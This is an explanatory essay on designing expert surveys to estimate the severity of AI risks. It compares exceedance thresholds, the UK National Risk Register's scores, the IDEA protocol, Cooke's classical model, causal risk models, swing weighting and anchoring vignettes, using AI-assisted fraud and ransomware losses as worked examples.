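> Consider fraud against people, companies and governments anywhere in the world from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031. Add up the money that victims, banks and insurers lose and do not recover, in 2026 US dollars. Subtract what they would have lost if no criminal had used AI and everything else had been the same. What is the probability that the difference will be more than $1 billion? What is the probability for each of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion?

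This wording settles the counting choices that split the experts in the 2026 Delphi study. Experts would rate a five-year total instead of a typical scam, and a criminal's profit would not offset a victim's loss. The baseline is an imagined world without criminal use of AI. Comparing the real world with that baseline also determines how much harm to attribute to AI, because a scam that would have worked just as well with a badly written email adds nothing to the difference between the two.

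Another organiser, such as a bank regulator, might want to subtract the fraud that AI helps banks stop, which this question leaves out by holding defences constant. Experts can work with either version as long as they all answer the same one.

Nobody can score the answers in 2032 because they can't observe a world without criminal use of AI. An organiser who wants answers that can be scored should ask about something observable, such as the losses in the FBI's annual report on internet crime, and accept that this total doesn't separate out AI's share.

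### From four answers to a curve

Suppose an expert answers as follows.

| Additional loss | Probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 97% |
| $10 billion | 85% |
| $100 billion | 40% |
| $1 trillion | 4% |

These are exceedance probabilities, so their curve cannot rise as the loss grows. If someone enters 40% for $100 billion and 45% for $1 trillion, an online form can flag the mistake immediately.

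Readers can also estimate the probability at thresholds the organiser never asked about. Between two neighbouring answers, P₁ at the amount x₁ and P₂ at the larger amount x₂, one can assume a power law:

P(H > x) = P₁ · (x / x₁)⁻ᵃ, where a = log(P₁ / P₂) / log(x₂ / x₁)

Between $100 billion and $1 trillion, the expert's probability falls tenfold while the loss rises tenfold, so a is 1. The chance of losing more than $200 billion, the amount in the Metaculus question, is then 20%. Between $10 billion and $100 billion, a is about 0.33, which gives a 50% chance of losing more than $50 billion, an amount that had no level of its own on the Delphi scale. This method still assumes a power law, but only between two of the expert's own answers rather than across the whole range of disasters.

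The curve also gives a minimum expected loss of about $81 billion, which assumes that every loss is at the bottom of its range. Half of that minimum comes from the 4% chance of losing more than $1 trillion.

Four thresholds still divide the possible losses into five ranges, so partition dependence remains. Organisers can check for it by giving half the panel a different set of thresholds that also includes $100 billion, then comparing the two halves' answers for that amount.

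### Five designs

Asking about several thresholds is one of at least five alternatives to a single severity rating.

| Design | What the expert provides | What comes out | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by harm area | A score for each kind of harm | A profile, or one combined score | Specialists for every harm area | Long use in government, which doesn't establish accuracy |
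| Several thresholds | The chance of exceeding each amount | A curve | A few more answers per risk | Comparisons follow from arithmetic, but answers may depend on the thresholds |
| Estimates with ranges | A low, high and best estimate | A distribution for one quantity | Discussion and test questions | Tests against known outcomes |
| Causal model | An estimate for each step towards harm | Dollars or deaths, traceable to the steps | Building and updating the model | Partial tests in cybersecurity |
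| Trade-off weights | How much one harm matters compared with another | A total across harm areas | Difficult value judgments | Known biases in how people set weights |

Organisers can combine these designs. For example, they could collect one curve for deaths and another for dollars, and let a government decide how the two compare.

### Separate scores in the UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment, gives each national emergency a separate score from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions of harm, including human welfare, the economy, security and international relations. It includes these examples of what the scores mean.

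| Score | Fatalities | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2. Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3. Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4. Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* replaced this edition in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the new edition's "moderate" level has the same upper limits of 200 deaths and 400 casualties, and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

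In the register, "casualties" covers illness, injury and mental health effects and has a separate row from fatalities. An accident that injures 500 people and kills nobody scores 4 for casualties and nothing for fatalities. The same accident had no clear place on the Delphi scale. The bands still need proofreading, because 17, 18 and 400 casualties each belong to two levels.

The scale suits national emergencies better than global ones. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at 5–25%, similar to the Delphi panel's figures for AI catastrophes. But the UK threshold for a catastrophe is just over 1,000 deaths, about a thousandth of the Delphi threshold.

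Officials then combine the scores. In the 2015 register, the UK government took the mean of five scores, but the 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. A cyberattack that scores 5 for economic damage and 1 on each of the other six dimensions has a mean score of about 1.6 and a highest score of 5. A hospital manager couldn't tell from either number that the attack is mainly a problem for banks, so organisers who collect separate scores should also publish them separately.

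Each score applies to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an emergency after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. Everyone therefore rates the same event, but the result depends on who wrote the scenario. Before 2023, the planning scenario for a pandemic was an illness like influenza. After COVID-19, the government began to use several different scenarios when one was not enough.

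Officials also use different periods, estimating the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years and the chance of attacks over two, but plot both on the same matrix. A cyberattack with a 3% chance over two years gets a likelihood score of 3. If the yearly chance stays the same, its chance over five years is 7.3%, which would score 4.

The register doesn't score fraud. The government classes fraud, like the effects of AI, as a "chronic" risk that wears society down gradually, and assesses it by a different process. According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), serious and organised crime costs at least £37 billion a year, which would count as a catastrophe every year on the register's cost scale. Officials avoided that absurd result by taking such crime off the scale, which is sensible for planning emergency responses. That wouldn't work for an AI risk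 survey, because many of the risks it covers are both chronic and acute.

### Estimates with ranges

Experts can also estimate the amount of harm directly. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their percentage confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss why they differ. Each makes a second estimate privately, and the organisers average the results.

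Suppose an expert thinks AI will add $8 billion to fraud losses, with a range of $2 billion to $40 billion, and is 70% confident in that range. Another expert is 90% confident in hers. To compare the two, organisers usually stretch each range to the same confidence by multiplying its distances from the best guess. Going from 70% to 90% multiplies them by 90/70, so the first range becomes about $0.3 billion to $49 billion. For losses that could vary by powers of ten, it makes more sense to multiply the distances on a log scale, which gives about $1.3 billion to $63 billion. The two methods give low ends that differ by a factor of more than four, so organisers should choose one before they see the answers.

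Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They asked 76 people with varying expertise to predict 14 outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef that would later be measured. Group averages almost always did better than individuals. The discussion helped clear up ambiguous wording and improved the second estimates. Clearing up wording may be the protocol's most useful feature for a severity survey, since someone who took "casualties" to include the injured would probably discover any misunderstanding before giving a final answer.

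The IDEA protocol usually weights every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every quantity. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should be below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

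Here are two invented experts after ten test questions.

| Where the true answers fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th percentile to median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

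calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in each range, pᵢ is the expected share, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't score well just by giving very wide ranges. Expert B's ranges missed the truth six times out of ten. Her calibration score is therefore nearly 400 times lower than A's, so she would have almost no influence on the result.

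Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They calculated the experts' weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and precision, because it produced ranges that were about twice as informative. Equal weights did somewhat better on statistical accuracy alone. The result is encouraging but modest, and Cooke was evaluating his own method.

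To test experts on AI fraud, an organiser could ask about last year's reported losses in different countries. Good test questions are much harder to find for a disaster that kills a million people. An expert who knows how much Australians lost to scams hasn't shown any insight into engineered viruses, and ten questions reveal little about how well anyone judges one-in-a-thousand events. Weighting experts by performance is therefore better suited to fraud, cybercrime and other risks with records than to misalignment.

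### Models that end in dollars or deaths

An expert who can't guess the total cost of AI-assisted attacks may still have a good idea of how often such attacks succeed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend setting out scenarios that trace each causal step from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is. They argue that the scenarios are needed for a comprehensive picture and the estimates for decisions about trade-offs.

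A very simple invented model of ransomware shows the idea.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attacks per group each year | 20 | 20 |
| Share that succeed | 25% | 40% |
| Loss from a successful attack | $4M | $4M |
| Total loss each year | $4B | $6.4B |

AI adds $2.4 billion in losses a year, or $12 billion over five years. The "without AI" column is the baseline, so nobody has to decide separately how much of the loss AI caused. If two experts disagree about the total, they can look for the row where they differ. A specialist in criminal markets can estimate the number of groups, while a security engineer estimates the success rate.

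The rows can also affect one another. If AI doubled the number of attacks without making them more successful, it would add $4 billion a year. If it also made them more successful, it would add $8.8 billion, more than the two separate increases together. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies between steps.

Lorenz and Fritz describe a 2025 study by Murray and colleagues that estimated one step in such a model. Cybersecurity experts looked at a task from a standard hacking test and assumed it was the hardest one a language model could solve. They then estimated the chance that someone using the model would succeed in developing malware, compared with 25% for someone without its help. They repeated this for five increasingly difficult tasks, which linked a model's test results to a real-world probability. AI companies mostly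 publish only the test results, which Touzet and colleagues regard as an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself.

Even when a question is broken into steps, people can misunderstand one of them. Lorenz and Fritz had panels of language models repeat a ransomware study by Barrett and colleagues, and one answer differed systematically from the human experts' answer. Lorenz and Fritz traced the difference to ambiguity in what the question told people to assume. Clearer instructions produced consistent estimates.

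Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the four inputs in the ransomware model could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16, although independent errors would partly cancel and leave a typical error of about fourfold. Such a model covers only the paths its designers thought of, which is manageable for ransomware because investigators have seen thousands of attacks, but is a serious weakness for the gradual loss of human judgment, which has no obvious sequence of steps and no agreed unit for measuring the final harm.

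Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in aviation and nuclear power. That supports the general approach, but engineers understand a reactor's components far better than anyone understands the inner workings of a language model. Causal models of AI risk make assumptions visible, which is the strongest argument for using them while their accuracy remains largely untested.

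### Weighing one harm against another

Separate estimates of deaths and dollars can produce a single ranking only if somebody decides how the two compare. Swing weighting is a way to ask for that decision openly instead of leaving it to the exchange rate implied by two anchors.

Suppose a disaster has killed 10,000 people, cost $100 billion and exposed the medical records of 100 million patients. The organiser asks the participant which harm she would undo first. She chooses the deaths, which get 100 points. She then gives 60 points to undoing the financial loss and 10 to undoing the leak. Her answers imply that a $100 billion loss is as bad as 6,000 deaths, or about $17 million per death. On the Delphi scale, the same loss was at the same threshold as a million deaths.

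Her weights convert the separate forecasts into points, which can be added into one total. If points rise in proportion to dollars lost and deaths, the fraud expert's minimum expected loss of $81 billion is worth about 48 points. A 5% chance of a million deaths is an expected toll of 50,000, or 500 points. A minister who values lives differently can change the weights without asking the experts for new forecasts.

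The value a participant implicitly puts on a death depends on the amounts in the question as well as the points she gives. If the disaster had killed a million people instead of 10,000, the financial loss should have been worth 0.6 points instead of 60. Von Nitzsch and Weber found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) that people tend to adjust far too little for such changes. A participant who still answered 60 would be valuing a death at about $167,000. Organisers can catch this by reading the implied price back to her and asking whether she accepts it.

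AI specialists have no special authority on how to weigh one kind of harm against another. They may know better than most people whether a model can help someone make a virus, but not how many stolen medical records are as bad as one death. A panel of citizens or elected officials would be a better choice for that part of the survey.

### Testing a scale before the survey

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of cases that every respondent rates in addition to answering the real question. Since the cases are the same for everyone, different ratings show that people are using the scale differently.

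King, Murray and colleagues introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). In their surveys, people in China rated their own say in government more highly than people in Mexico did, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. Respondents also rated fictional people with different amounts of political influence. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people, the order of the two countries reversed.

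One vignette in a severity survey might describe an attack that closes 40 hospitals for three weeks, kills 60 patients and costs $3 billion. Suppose two experts both rate AI fraud 4 out of 5, but one rates the hospital attack 3 and the other rates it 5. The first thinks fraud is worse than the attack and the second thinks it is less bad, a disagreement that their fraud ratings alone would not show.

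The comparison works only if both experts picture the same attack and use the scale the same way for the attack as for fraud. Both assumptions can fail when a vignette is vague. For instance, an expert might imagine many more deaths than the description mentions, because closed hospitals usually lead to deaths that nobody counts at the time.

Vignettes also reveal gaps in a scale with little effort. Asking twenty people to rate a $50 billion loss and an accident with 500 injuries and no deaths would have produced scattered answers, showing where the Delphi scale's table needed revision. The pilot's six think-aloud interviews were too few to measure how much a panel disagrees.

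Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors. They don't describe a procedure, but participants could, for example, place 30 outcomes, such as a stolen election or a week without electricity, on a scale of equivalent deaths. They would then read each other's anonymous reasons and place the outcomes again. The researchers could reuse their existing test for consensus, which requires more than 60% of answers to be exactly on the median and 90% to be within one point of it. An outcome that failed the test would be a poor anchor, because raters would have different ideas of how bad it is.

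Saeri and colleagues distinguish between factual disagreements, which better evidence could in principle settle, and disagreements about values, which it couldn't. For disputes that a Delphi study can't resolve, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. That could help two experts who disagree about what a long power cut does to a city, but it would help less if they agreed on the consequences and cared about them differently. The survey should record outcomes that experts value differently in a separate column and report them separately.

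### Is this too much work for 24 risks?

Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad because a finer breakdown would have asked too much of the experts in a three-round study. This concern is reasonable, since experts already gave 38 answers for each risk: ten numbers for severity (five levels in two scenarios), seven ratings of how vulnerable different actors were, seven of how responsible those actors were, and 14 for industry sectors. An expert who rated eight risks gave roughly 300 answers in the first round.

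Only about 80 of those answers concerned severity. The table shows how many severity answers there would be with four thresholds instead of five levels, again for eight risks and two scenarios.

| Severity questions | Severity answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels, as in the study | 80 | 304 |
| Four thresholds for deaths only | 64 | 288 |
| Four thresholds each for deaths and dollars | 128 | 352 |
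| Four thresholds for each of the ten harm areas | 640 | 864 |

The objection rules out asking for ten curves for every risk, but it is weak against asking for two, which would make the survey about 16% longer and would separate mass death from financial loss. The organisers could more than make up the difference by dropping the 14 ratings of industry sectors, which account for 112 answers. Counting answers understates the added work, because estimating the extra fraud that AI causes takes more thought than choosing "highly vulnerable" from a list. But the experts already had to do much of that thinking to fill in the existing scale, and they also had to guess what the question meant.

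Causal models and test questions take far more time and money. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz propose language models as a cheaper panel. In their tests, two models from 2025 predicted how often AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks, with average errors of about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. However, the models' uncertainty ranges contained the true value in only 39–80% of cases. Their estimates also differed most from human experts' on long-term projections and open-ended counts, and estimating an AI risk's severity over five years involves both. Such a panel is more useful for finding ambiguous questions in a draft than for replacing the experts.

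An organiser could therefore use two stages. Experts would first answer threshold questions about deaths and dollars for all 24 risks. Perhaps five risks would then get a causal model, a discussion among specialists and test questions where suitable ones exist. Saeri and colleagues similarly suggest looking more closely at variation within the highest-priority risks. The five shouldn't be chosen on first-stage scores alone, because overreliance would again rank near the bottom if the questions covered only deaths and dollars.
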